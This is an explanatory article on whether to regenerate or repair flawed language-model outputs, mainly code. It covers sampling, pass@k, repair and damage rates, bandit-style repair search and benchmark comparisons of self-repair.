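# Regenerating or repairing flawed AI outputs

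## What are the ways of dealing with a flawed AI output?

The two broad ways of dealing with a faulty AI output are regeneration and repair. Regeneration means discarding the output and producing a new one from the original request or an improved version of it. Repair means correcting the faulty output. The choice comes up with anything a language model writes, including essays, proofs and instructions for robots, but researchers have studied it mostly in computer code, where a test can show within seconds whether an output works. Many programming tools now make the choice automatically. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the tool generates code, checks it, and sends any errors back to the model for another try, until the code passes or the tool reaches a fixed limit.

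A very small failure is enough to show the options. Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The person has three tests. The function correctly returns 5 for [5] and 2 for [3, 1, 2]. For [4, 1, 3, 2], it returns 3 instead of 2.5, which is halfway between the two middle values. The code works for lists of odd length but has no case for lists of even length.

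### Five responses to one failed test

The easiest response is blind resampling, which means sending the same request again without mentioning the failed attempt, then running the tests on the new output. This works if the model includes the even-length case at least some of the time. A person who has understood the failure can do better by changing the request, for instance by adding that a list of even length needs the mean of its two middle values. This is still regeneration, because the new request doesn't include the failed function. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) announced that users of the company's programming assistant can either reload a response or edit the message that led to it.

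In self-repair, the model that wrote the failed function tries to fix it. In the protocol of *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), the repair prompt contains the original problem, the previous code and the error message, and the model gets up to four rounds of repair. Here the error message would report that the function returned 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2] where the test expected 2.5. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) adds a step in which a model first writes a short explanation of why the code failed, and the repair prompt then includes that explanation. Because diagnosis and correction are separate steps, a different model or a person can supply the diagnosis.

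Sometimes there is no error message to show the model. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tried a prompt without one, which tells the model to review its previous response, find problems and improve the answer. With such a prompt, the model has to work out for itself that even-length lists are a problem. It also has no evidence that a problem exists, because a correct function would get the same instruction.

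The last way is for a person to patch the output by hand. They add a line that averages the two middle values when the length is even, and leave the rest of the function unchanged.

### Why a second attempt differs from the first

Blind resampling repeats a request that has just failed. This can produce a different output because language models generate text partly at random. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

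Suppose that after the sorting line the model gives a 70% probability to a token that leads to the flawed ending and 30% to one that begins a check for even length. Those probabilities are unchanged at temperature 1. They become about 84% and 16% at 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every attempt has the same bug. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) describes preparing an experiment on small code models in which each retry at temperature 0 returned the same program byte for byte. Verma therefore ran all the retries at 0.8.

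On a busy commercial server, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. That tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from there. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that in the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The first difference came at around the 103rd token, and a three-line function would probably have ended well before that. This variation is an unintended effect of server load and a poor substitute for sampling.

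Users cannot always adjust the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests to those two models. To get more varied attempts from them, users have to vary the prompt.

A second attempt also depends on the context window, which is all the text a model can draw on while it writes, including earlier messages, tool results and the response so far. For the largest Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. A retry does not change the model, so only the text in the window can carry over from one attempt to the next. Blind resampling leaves the window as it was before the failure. Self-repair adds the failed function and the error message, which gives the model more information but can also keep the new version too close to the old one, a tendency called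 anchoring. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

### Verifiers, pass@k and best-of-n

Before any of these responses can start, a verifier has to judge the output to be flawed. In the example, the verifier is the set of three tests. In other cases it can be a compiler, a second model that gives scores, a vote among several answers, or a person.

The verifier matters most when there are several attempts to choose from. Two terms used in this situation, pass@k and best-of-n, are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent outputs is correct, whether or not anyone could pick it out. (Coverage is the share of tasks in a set for which at least one candidate is correct.) Best-of-n means generating n outputs independently and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. If five attempts at the median function include two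 that handle even lengths, the set counts as a success for pass@5, but best-of-5 succeeds only if the verifier picks one of those two. A verifier that runs all three tests would do so, but one that runs only the first two could not tell the correct versions from the incorrect ones.

Gu and colleagues faced this gap in their experiments on programming problems. Each problem came with a few public tests, and a model wrote more. Best-of-n kept the program that passed the most of these tests, and the researchers then judged it on a larger set of private tests that had not been used to choose it. For mathematics problems, they took a majority vote, which needs no tests and assumes that correct answers will agree more often than wrong ones.

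### What each strategy keeps

The strategies differ mainly in what they keep from the failed attempt, which can include the conversation, the output itself, the lessons learned and the state of the environment. The environment hardly matters for a single function, but it matters a great deal for an agent, which is a model that repeatedly runs commands, edits files or operates other software, reads the result and decides what to do next. A failed agent run can leave half-edited files behind. Two of the options in the table exist only for agents. A rollback returns the run to a saved earlier state and continues from there, while a cold restart returns to the original state and keeps nothing from the failed attempt.

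| Strategy | Conversation | Failed output | Environment | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Up to the request | Discarded | Reset | None |
| Regeneration with a better prompt | Up to the request, which changes | Discarded | Reset | Whatever the person adds to the request |
| Self-repair from an error message | All of it, or only the last attempt | Kept | Kept or reset | The error message and any explanation |
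| Self-repair with no outside information | All of it, or only the last attempt | Kept | Kept or reset | The model's own critique |
| Human patch | Not needed | Kept, apart from the correction | Kept | In the correction |
| Rollback | Up to the saved point | Work up to the saved point | As saved | None, unless someone adds a summary |
| Cold restart | Discarded | Discarded | Original state | None |

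One option is to discard the flawed output but keep the lessons from its failure, which can work much better than editing the output. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested a small code model that wrote programs for a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. The study collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries for each, resetting the scene every time. Blind resampling recovered 68.3% of the failures. Recovery rose to 85.3% when the model wrote a new program from a prompt that omitted the failed code but included a few short instructions chosen by type of failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. Recovery fell to 21.4% when the prompt included the same kind of instructions but also showed the failed program and asked the model to edit it. The editing prompt was also worded differently, so the failed code may not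 account for the whole drop.

The "lessons" in this experiment were also less specific to each failure than they look. Instructions taken from other failures at the same task, with a different diagnosis where one was available, did just as well, at 86.1%. The benefit seems to have come from general advice about the task, which could have gone into the first prompt.

An agent's environment is harder to restore than its conversation. Anthropic documents a rewind menu in Claude Code, its programming agent, that lets a user restore the files, the conversation, or both to their state before any earlier prompt, or compress part of the conversation into a summary. Restoring only the files would return the project to its state before the flawed median function was written, while the model could still see the function and the failed test in the conversation. But the menu does not undo changes the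 agent made by running shell commands, and it usually misses edits made outside the session, so an apparently fresh run may start with changes left over from the last one.

### Where regeneration shades into repair

In practice, the two strategies differ by degree. Kiecker and colleagues define repair as "feedback-driven regeneration", which fairly describes the many tools that show the model its failed code and the errors, then have it write the whole program again. Given the median function and its failed test, a model might change only the last line, or it might discard the code and call the median function in Python's standard library, which would be called repair even though none of the failed code was kept. Conversely, Aphale and Singh's most successful retries belong to the research on self-repair, although the model never saw the program it was meant to repair. It is more useful to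 distinguish the strategies by whether the failed output is in the context window when the model writes the next one.

Chat products separate regeneration from repair by giving regeneration its own button. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of the design guidelines that Amazon Web Services publishes, specifies that the button sends exactly the same input again, replaces the old reply and removes every message after it. Someone who asked for the median function, asked two follow-up questions and then regenerated the function would lose both follow-ups. Typing "try again" instead adds a new message and leaves the failed function in the conversation, so the result is closer to self-repair with no outside information.

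GitLab's *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a specification for the chat assistant on the company's code-hosting service, describes typing "try again" as unreliable because the model may take it literally or drift from the original request. The specified retry button resends the original prompt instead. The user can still page back through older attempts, but the next message includes only the attempt on display. The button also fetches the current version of any file the prompt refers to, so the input may differ slightly on a retry. Other buttons change the request on purpose. The menu in Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* has "Add Details" and "More Concise" next to "Try Again", and the first two are forms of regeneration with a better prompt.

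### Four measures for comparing them

Success rates can easily make a repair method look better than it is, because any second attempt has some chance of succeeding. In Verma's main experiment, the smallest of three Qwen2.5-Coder models solved 56.6% of 378 short Python tasks on the first try. Up to eight rounds of self-repair from test output raised this to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points, but eight rounds of blind resampling raised it to 74.9%. To account for the effect of extra attempts, Olausson and colleagues compare self-repair with the same number of fresh samples rather than with a single attempt.

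The second measure, compute, depends on what one counts. Two strategies may produce the same number of programs while one reads and writes far more text. The difference is trivial for a three-line function. For an agent with a history of 200,000 tokens, each further step with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1.60 in input alone at Anthropic's list price, or 4 cents if the history is still in the provider's cache. A cold restart avoids that cost but adds the cost of redoing the discarded work.

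Hidden defects are faults that remain after an output has passed its checks. The median function, for example, crashes on an empty list, which none of the three tests covers. A human patch for even-length lists would most likely leave that fault in place. A regenerated version might happen to handle the empty list, or it might introduce another fault that the tests also miss.

The last measure is human time. Someone has to understand the function before patching it, though checking one added line afterwards is quick. Resampling doesn't require understanding the failed version, but whoever will rely on the new one has to read all of it, and each further attempt that passes the tests but still looks wrong requires another full reading.

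## How should a fixed budget be split between new attempts and repairs?

A sensible way to split a fixed budget is to put each part of it into whichever new attempt or repair has the best chance of success for the budget it uses. Nobody knows those chances exactly, and they change as failures accumulate. Simple probability theory shows how they change and why it can be right to start with new attempts and switch to repairs later.

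### The chance that one of several attempts works

Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p each time it tries. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. When p is known, a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success, which is still 0.3. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before only because an earlier attempt is more likely to have worked already.

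People usually measure p as an average over a set of tasks, and putting that average into the formula can give a misleading result. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.8, and half are hard, with a success probability of 0.1. The second column of the table applies the formula to the average, 0.45. The third column correctly applies the formula to the easy and hard tasks separately and then averages the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k for a set of tasks in this second way.

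| Fresh attempts | Formula with the average p | True coverage | Chance that the next attempt works if all have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 57.5% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 63.2% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 70.5% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 82.6% | 10.0% |

Reaching 95% coverage takes 22 attempts, while the shortcut gives about five. Most of the easy tasks are solved after one or two attempts, so further attempts mainly help the hard tasks, which improve slowly. The failure probability (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its average across tasks is at least as large as its value at the average p. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this to show that the average p overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the same point about repeated security assessments and notes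 that it holds even when the attempts at each task are independent.

The overstatement is worst when some tasks are nearly impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage after k attempts is then 1 − 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts solve 90% of the tasks and 99 attempts solve 99%. Using the average p of 0.5, the shortcut would predict 99% after seven attempts. If the spread instead starts at some minimum above 0, the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each attempt.

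### Resample first, then repair

The last column of the table comes from updating the probability that a task is easy after each failure. Before the first attempt, a task is equally likely to be easy or hard. An easy task fails with probability 0.2 and a hard one with probability 0.9, so after one failure the probability that the task is easy is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The chance that another fresh attempt works is then 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 0.23. After two failures, the probability that the task is easy is only about 5%, and the chance that a fresh attempt works drops to about 0.13. The model is as capable as before, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard.

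Now suppose a repair uses as much of the budget as a fresh attempt and always has a 0.2 probability of success. A fresh attempt is slightly better after the first failure, when its probability of success is 0.23, but worse after the second, when it falls to 0.13. With a budget of three tries, two fresh attempts followed by one repair solve 66.0% of tasks, compared with 63.2% for three fresh attempts and 64.8% for one fresh attempt followed by two repairs.

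When two options differ in cost, starting with the one that has the higher success probability per unit of cost gives the lower expected total. Suppose options A and B succeed with probabilities a and b and cost x and y. Trying A first costs x, plus y if A fails, for an expected total of x + (1 − a)y. Trying B first has an expected total of y + (1 − b)x. The first total is lower exactly when a/x is greater than b/y. In the example, a repair that costs half as much as a fresh attempt would be worth trying straight after the first failure.

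Counting attempts instead of tokens can therefore give a wrong answer, though counting tokens doesn't always favour repair. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compares writing a whole new program with replacing only a short span of the failed one, at a place chosen from the test results. A replacement took about 22 tokens on average, and a new program took 371. Sixteen replacements, about 350 tokens in total, solved 6.8% of the cases, while a single new program solved 10.1%. Repair was the better choice only when the budget was too small for one new program. These counts exclude the text the model had to read, which understates the tokens used by the repairs, because their prompts contained the whole file.

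The rule assumes that a test can recognise success and that a failure of one option doesn't change the other's chance of success. It also accounts only for the next step, so it assigns no value to a repair that fails but leaves the program closer to working.

The constant repair probability in the example is also unrealistic. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 93 of 257 short Python problems at the first attempt. The first round of self-repair fixed 63% of those failures, and the next three rounds fixed 38%, 19% and 6% of what was left. The estimated chance of a successful repair should therefore be lowered after each failure, as it is for fresh attempts, because the programs still broken after several rounds are mostly the ones that are hard to fix. Someone who budgets for five rounds using only the first round's success rate will greatly overestimate how much the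 last three will fix.

### Revision that can also do damage

So far, only failed outputs were revised. Without a test, a model may also revise an output that was already correct and break it. The standard description is a chain with two states, correct and incorrect. In each round, an incorrect output becomes correct with probability r (the repair rate), and a correct one becomes incorrect with probability d (the damage rate).

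If a share p of the outputs is correct before the round, then p(1 − d) were correct and stay correct, and (1 − p)r were incorrect and become correct. Adding these and subtracting the original p gives the gain from one round:

gain = (1 − p)r − pd

A round of repair raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy p is below r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it fixes and d is the share of correct answers it breaks. If r is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. With these rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60% after one round, but a model that starts at 90% falls to 84%.

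*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this formula holds exactly for any set of outputs that someone judges before and after revision. The formula also appears in SELF-POT, the benchmark that *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare revision with parallel sampling. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate for revision to help, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. It corrected 40% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones. Because 419 of its answers had been right and only 81 wrong, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

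If revision continues, accuracy approaches a limit of r/(r + d) from above or below, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − d. In the example, the limit is 75%, and each round covers 40% of the remaining distance. The starting accuracy affects how long this takes but not the limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it with eight models on eight benchmarks. They measured the rates in a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched the accuracy over five rounds. The limit can be very low. In one setup with repeated bug-fixing and no tests, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured a repair rate of 6% and a damage rate of 29%, which would lead to a long-run accuracy of about 17%.

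Average rates, like an average p, can hide differences between tasks. Reitich measured rates on one set of arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy on sets with a different mix of difficulty. The average error was 7.1 percentage points with rates pooled over all the problems and 3.8 points with separate rates for each level of difficulty.

### What a test changes

The damage term pd comes from revising outputs that were already correct. A test that ends the loop as soon as an output passes prevents this, if it passes every correct output and fails every incorrect one. The gain is then (1 − p)r, and the chance of still having a wrong output after t rounds is (1 − p)(1 − r)^t, which goes to zero however small r is, as long as r stays constant. This expression has the same form as the one for repeated sampling, so with a perfect test, the choice between repairing and resampling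 depends once more on their chances of success per unit of budget.

An older result with GPT-4 on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fits this account. The procedure revised only the answers known to be wrong, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. As Reitich notes, no correct answer could have been lost, so exactly four of the nine wrong answers were corrected. Letting the model revise any answer, but telling it which ones are correct, protects correct answers nearly as well. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models given this information kept between 97% and 99.9% of their correct answers when they answered again.

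Suppose a real test wrongly rejects a share e of correct outputs and wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect ones. The gain from a round becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)r − ped. Wrong rejections bring back some of the damage by sending correct outputs to repair, which can break them. Wrong acceptances stop the loop while the output is still faulty, and in every further round the test may accept another faulty version. If half the first outputs are correct, repairs work 20% of the time and the test wrongly accepts 10% of faulty versions, even an unlimited number of rounds yields only 82% correct outputs.

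When a test sometimes rejects correct outputs and approves wrong ones, its verdict is better treated as evidence than as proof. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an output is correct and revises it only if that probability is below r/(r + d), where r is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong output and d is the chance that it breaks a correct one. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct, and a reviewing model approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the others. An approved output then has an 87% chance of being correct, and a rejected one has a 16% chance. With a threshold of 75%, the approved output should be left alone and the rejected one revised.

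In a mathematics setting chosen to stress the repair loop, the share of correct answers was 60.6 percentage points higher with this method than with a fixed five rounds of repair, and the method used an average of 0.72 rounds. The gap is so large because the fixed loop did so much damage; the highest damage rate Wu and colleagues measured was close to 94%. They also warn against judging progress by the share of approved outputs, because if the reviewer's error rates drift from round to round, approvals can rise while the number of correct outputs falls.

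### REx: choosing what to repair

After a few rounds there are usually several failed programs, and any of them could be repaired next. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between them as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that looks best (exploitation) and machines that might turn out to be better (exploration). Here each program is a machine, and asking the model to repair it is a play.

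Their algorithm, REx, uses a method called Thompson sampling. It represents what is known about each option as a probability distribution, draws one random number from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. A promising option usually wins, but one that has had few tries still gets a chance. REx works as follows:

1. Start with a pool that contains only an empty program.
2. For each program in the pool, work out h, the share of tests it passes, and N, the number of failed attempts to repair it.
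3. For each program, draw a random number from the beta distribution with parameters 1 + Ch and 1 + C(1 − h) + N, where C is a constant that sets how much the test results count. For the empty program, use 1 and 1 + N.
4. Take the program with the highest number and ask the model to repair it, showing the model one of the tests it fails. If this is the empty program, ask for a new program from scratch.
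5. If the new program passes every test, stop. Otherwise add one to N for the program just tried, put the new program in the pool, and go back to step 2.

REx thus treats regeneration and repair as options in the same pool, and each becomes less likely to be chosen as it fails. The average of the beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. With C set to 20, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with an average of 0.77, which drops to 0.53 after ten failed repairs. A fresh start begins at 0.5 and drops to 0.08 after ten failures. These values are far too high to be realistic chances of success, but REx uses them only to rank the options.

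Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 and other models on competition programming, visual puzzles and a software verification task. They compared it with always repairing the program that passes the most tests, working through the programs level by level, and repairing a fixed number of initial programs in turn. REx needed roughly half as many model calls on the hardest programming problems, and between a fifth and a half as many on the verification task. The reduction was smaller on the puzzles, and there was none on introductory programming problems. REx solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives when the budget was large. Tang and colleagues concluded that progress on the hardest problems would more likely come from better models than from better ways of organising the search.

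Later work has used more information than the share of tests passed. Two programs can pass the same number of tests when one has a single small mistake and the other has several that interact. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CodeTriage, to predict how many more revisions each proposed fix would need to reach a working program. It bases this on the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a short description of the fix. They replayed several search methods on 5,001 recorded trees of repairs, all of which contained a solution. CodeTriage found one after 11.5 revisions on average. The best earlier method by this measure, a form of tree search called AB-MCTS, needed 14.6, and picking fixes at random needed 16.5.

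The advantage was much smaller in live use with eleven other models. With a budget of 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%. The experiments also tested only ways of ordering repairs, because every search tree starts from one faulty program and the search can't discard it and make a new attempt.

In one variation, the search ranked fixes only by the chance that the very next program would work. It needed 15% more revisions than when it also counted fixes likely to succeed a few steps later. The one-step rule is a reasonable starting point, but it undervalues fixes that make partial progress.

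### When earlier attempts help later ones

Best-of-n is a parallel method, in which no attempt depends on any other. A sequential method shows the model some of its earlier attempts. Both have theoretical arguments in their favor, and the main question is whether what the model learns from its earlier attempts outweighs how much they constrain it.

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, set out conditions under which the sequential approach needs fewer samples. They assume that a model has learned from a mixture of sources that answer questions in different ways, some much better suited to a given problem than others. A fresh attempt draws on the whole mixture. If the prompt also contains several good answers, the model can infer which kind of source they came from and produce more like them. The paper's method scores every new answer, adds it to the prompt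 only if the score is above a threshold, and returns the highest-scoring answer overall. This differs from repair because the model uses the earlier answers as good examples and doesn't have to correct them.

The saving appears only on hard problems. Suppose it takes about 50 samples to collect enough good answers for the prompt. If best-of-n would find the best answer within 50 samples anyway, the sequential method has no advantage. If best-of-n would need 5,000, the bound for the sequential method can be as low as about 500, the square root of 50 × 5,000. (This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes that the best source finds the answer quickly.)

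The theory also requires scores that can identify good answers before the search has found the best one. With a pass-or-fail test, the first answer good enough to show the model is already a solution, so the search is over. If the scoring model gives high marks to bad answers, the method feeds them back to the model and makes the error worse.

In tests with two small Qwen3 models on mathematics and science questions, the filtered method beat best-of-n, although best-of-n gradually caught up on three of the five benchmarks as the budget grew. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, showing the model all its earlier answers, good and bad, did slightly worse than best-of-n at the three easier levels and substantially better at the two hardest.

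Failed attempts can also be useful, at least with a very large budget. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a small model on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One method used only independent attempts, and the other allowed a second try after the model learned that its first had failed. Independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few of them, but the method with second tries needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts. Few users would generate that many, so the result for small budgets is more relevant to everyday use.

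An ordinary repair loop may already balance exploration and exploitation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) observes that training data includes many histories of failed attempts followed by a working solution. A model trained on them might choose its next program roughly in proportion to its chance of being correct, as Thompson sampling does. The evidence is indirect. Over successive rounds, the programs remained varied while gradually converging.

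Gu and colleagues found much less exploration when they tested reasoning models on mathematics and code. Parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling, and the biggest reason was that the models tried fewer different solutions once they had seen their earlier ones. Both findings may be right, because the prompts in these experiments gave no test results. Without real feedback, a model has little to go on except its previous answer, and so has less reason to change direction.

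### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary program search systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, combine the two strategies on a larger scale. The system generates many programs, scores them and asks a model to modify the best ones, then repeats the scoring and modification with the new versions. The first round is plain resampling, and later rounds resemble repair, except that the programs may already work and only need to become faster or more accurate.

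Making new attempts and then repairing a promising one can beat either strategy alone. Suppose a solution needs two separate ideas, and a fresh attempt includes each of them with probability 0.05. Both appear in one attempt out of 400. But if the score can be used to identify programs that have one of the ideas, it takes about ten attempts to find one. If each modification then keeps that idea and adds the other with probability 0.05, completing the solution takes about twenty more attempts, or around 30 in total instead of 400. Repairing a single program from the start could waste most of the budget on one that has neither idea.

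A bad modification does less damage here than in a simple chain of revisions, because it wastes only one attempt and the earlier program stays in the pool. However, the method depends on a score that rises with partial progress. If the score stays at zero until both ideas are present, the system can't use it to choose which programs to keep. And if the system keeps only the top few, they may all be variations on one approach that won't work, so such systems usually preserve some variety on purpose.

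### When to abandon a long attempt

The calculations above assume that each attempt uses a fixed amount of the budget. But a chain of repairs or an agent run has no fixed length, so we also have to decide when to give up on it. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models, for algorithms that make random choices and always finish with a correct answer but take an unpredictable amount of time.

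Restarting helps when the run times have a heavy tail, meaning a few runs take far longer than the rest. A program that finishes in 10 minutes half the time and in 1,000 minutes otherwise takes 505 minutes on average. Restarting it whenever it hasn't finished after 10 minutes cuts the average to 20 minutes, because it needs two tries on average. The expected total time with a cutoff is the average time spent per try divided by the probability of finishing before the cutoff. Restarting makes no difference if the chance of finishing in the next minute is always the same, and it wastes work if that chance rises as the run goes on.

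In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that when the distribution of run times is known, the best strategy is to use the same cutoff every time. They also found a schedule for when the distribution is unknown, with run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Most runs are short, and a run of double the length follows each time two runs of the same length have failed. The schedule's expected total time is longer than the best cutoff's by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best cutoff's expected time. No other schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can do better by more than a constant factor.

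For repairs, the unit could be one round. A tool would try one round on a fresh program, one on another, then two on a third. The proof assumes that restarts are independent and that success is recognisable, so it doesn't cover a restart that carries over notes from the failed run.

A falling repair rate is not enough to show that restarting early will help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 63% to 6% over four rounds, which could mean that its runs got stuck, but could also mean that the remaining problems were too hard for the model, in which case a fresh start would fail as well. Running the same task several times from the beginning helps distinguish these explanations. If some runs finish quickly and others get stuck, an early cutoff will save time. If they all get stuck, the budget is better spent on a stronger model or a better prompt.

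## Does a model fix its own code better than it rewrites it from scratch?

When both strategies get the same number of attempts, self-repair usually scores within a few percentage points of regeneration, either above or below. It does better with stronger models and when a good diagnosis comes from outside the model.

### The repair tree

Olausson and colleagues made an early equal-budget comparison in 2023, when some reports of gains from self-repair did not account for the extra compute it used. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on two sets of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 short functions to complete. They also used 300 problems from APPS, a harder set with introductory, interview and competition levels.

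Their method builds a repair tree. The model first writes several independent programs. For each program that fails the tests, it then writes one or more explanations of the fault, each with a repaired version. To keep the budget equal, the researchers counted every program in the tree and compared the tree's success rate with pass@k for the same number of fresh programs. This count leaves out the text of the explanations, which slightly favours repair.

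On APPS, GPT-4 did best with many drafts and few repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each (20 programs) had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 programs written from scratch, so if the fresh programs solved 50% of the problems, the drafts and repairs would solve 52.5%. Two drafts with ten repairs each (22 programs) had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh programs. This is probably because ten drafts are more likely than two to include one that is nearly right, and repairs achieve little if both drafts take a mistaken approach. For every model, adding drafts improved the result relative to fresh programs, while adding repairs per draft seldom helped enough to justify the extra programs.

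The benefit varied widely across models and benchmarks. With GPT-4, the best repair setup beat writing fresh programs by 8% on APPS. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts, but it gained up to 34% on the competition problems. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval but mostly matched or trailed its baseline on APPS.

On APPS, 28.8% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests at the introductory level, and fewer than 9% passed at the two harder levels. But a high repair rate does not predict whether repairing code will work better than rewriting it, because problems that are easy to repair are usually also easy to solve from scratch.

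The researchers also simulated how people use a chat assistant, where someone gets one program, tries to have it debugged, and eventually gives up and starts again. The simulation stopped at the first success and counted all generated tokens, including explanations. The main patterns remained, but repair helped somewhat less, especially where the model already succeeded often without it.

### Better explanations make repairs work

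Diagnosis was the weak step. When Code Llama repaired its HumanEval programs using its own explanations of the errors, 9.1% of the repairs passed, compared with 20.1% using explanations from GPT-3.5 and 39.3% using explanations from GPT-4. Whenever a weaker model used a stronger model's explanations, its repairs did better than an equal number of programs it wrote from scratch. The arrangement may still be inefficient, because the study did not compare it with having the stronger model write the programs itself with the same effort.

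In one case, GPT-4 misdiagnosed the bug in a program meant to count votes and name the candidate with more votes than any other. The bug was that the program also required the winner to have more than half of all the votes. GPT-4 recommended changing "more than half" to "at least half" instead of removing the requirement.

Olausson and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students and one machine learning engineer to test how much a better diagnosis could help. Two participants worked on each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs to explain its faults, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. It rose from 19.3% to 45.7% on interview problems and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition problems.

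The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution from them. However, participants could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the experiment compares people helped by a model with a model alone. The researchers also did not record how long the explanations took to write, which matters when deciding whether to supply one.

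### What newer models gain from repair

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur tested seven newer models on HumanEval and on 257 short Python problems from the MBPP set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and after two and four rounds of repair.

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first attempt | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
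|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

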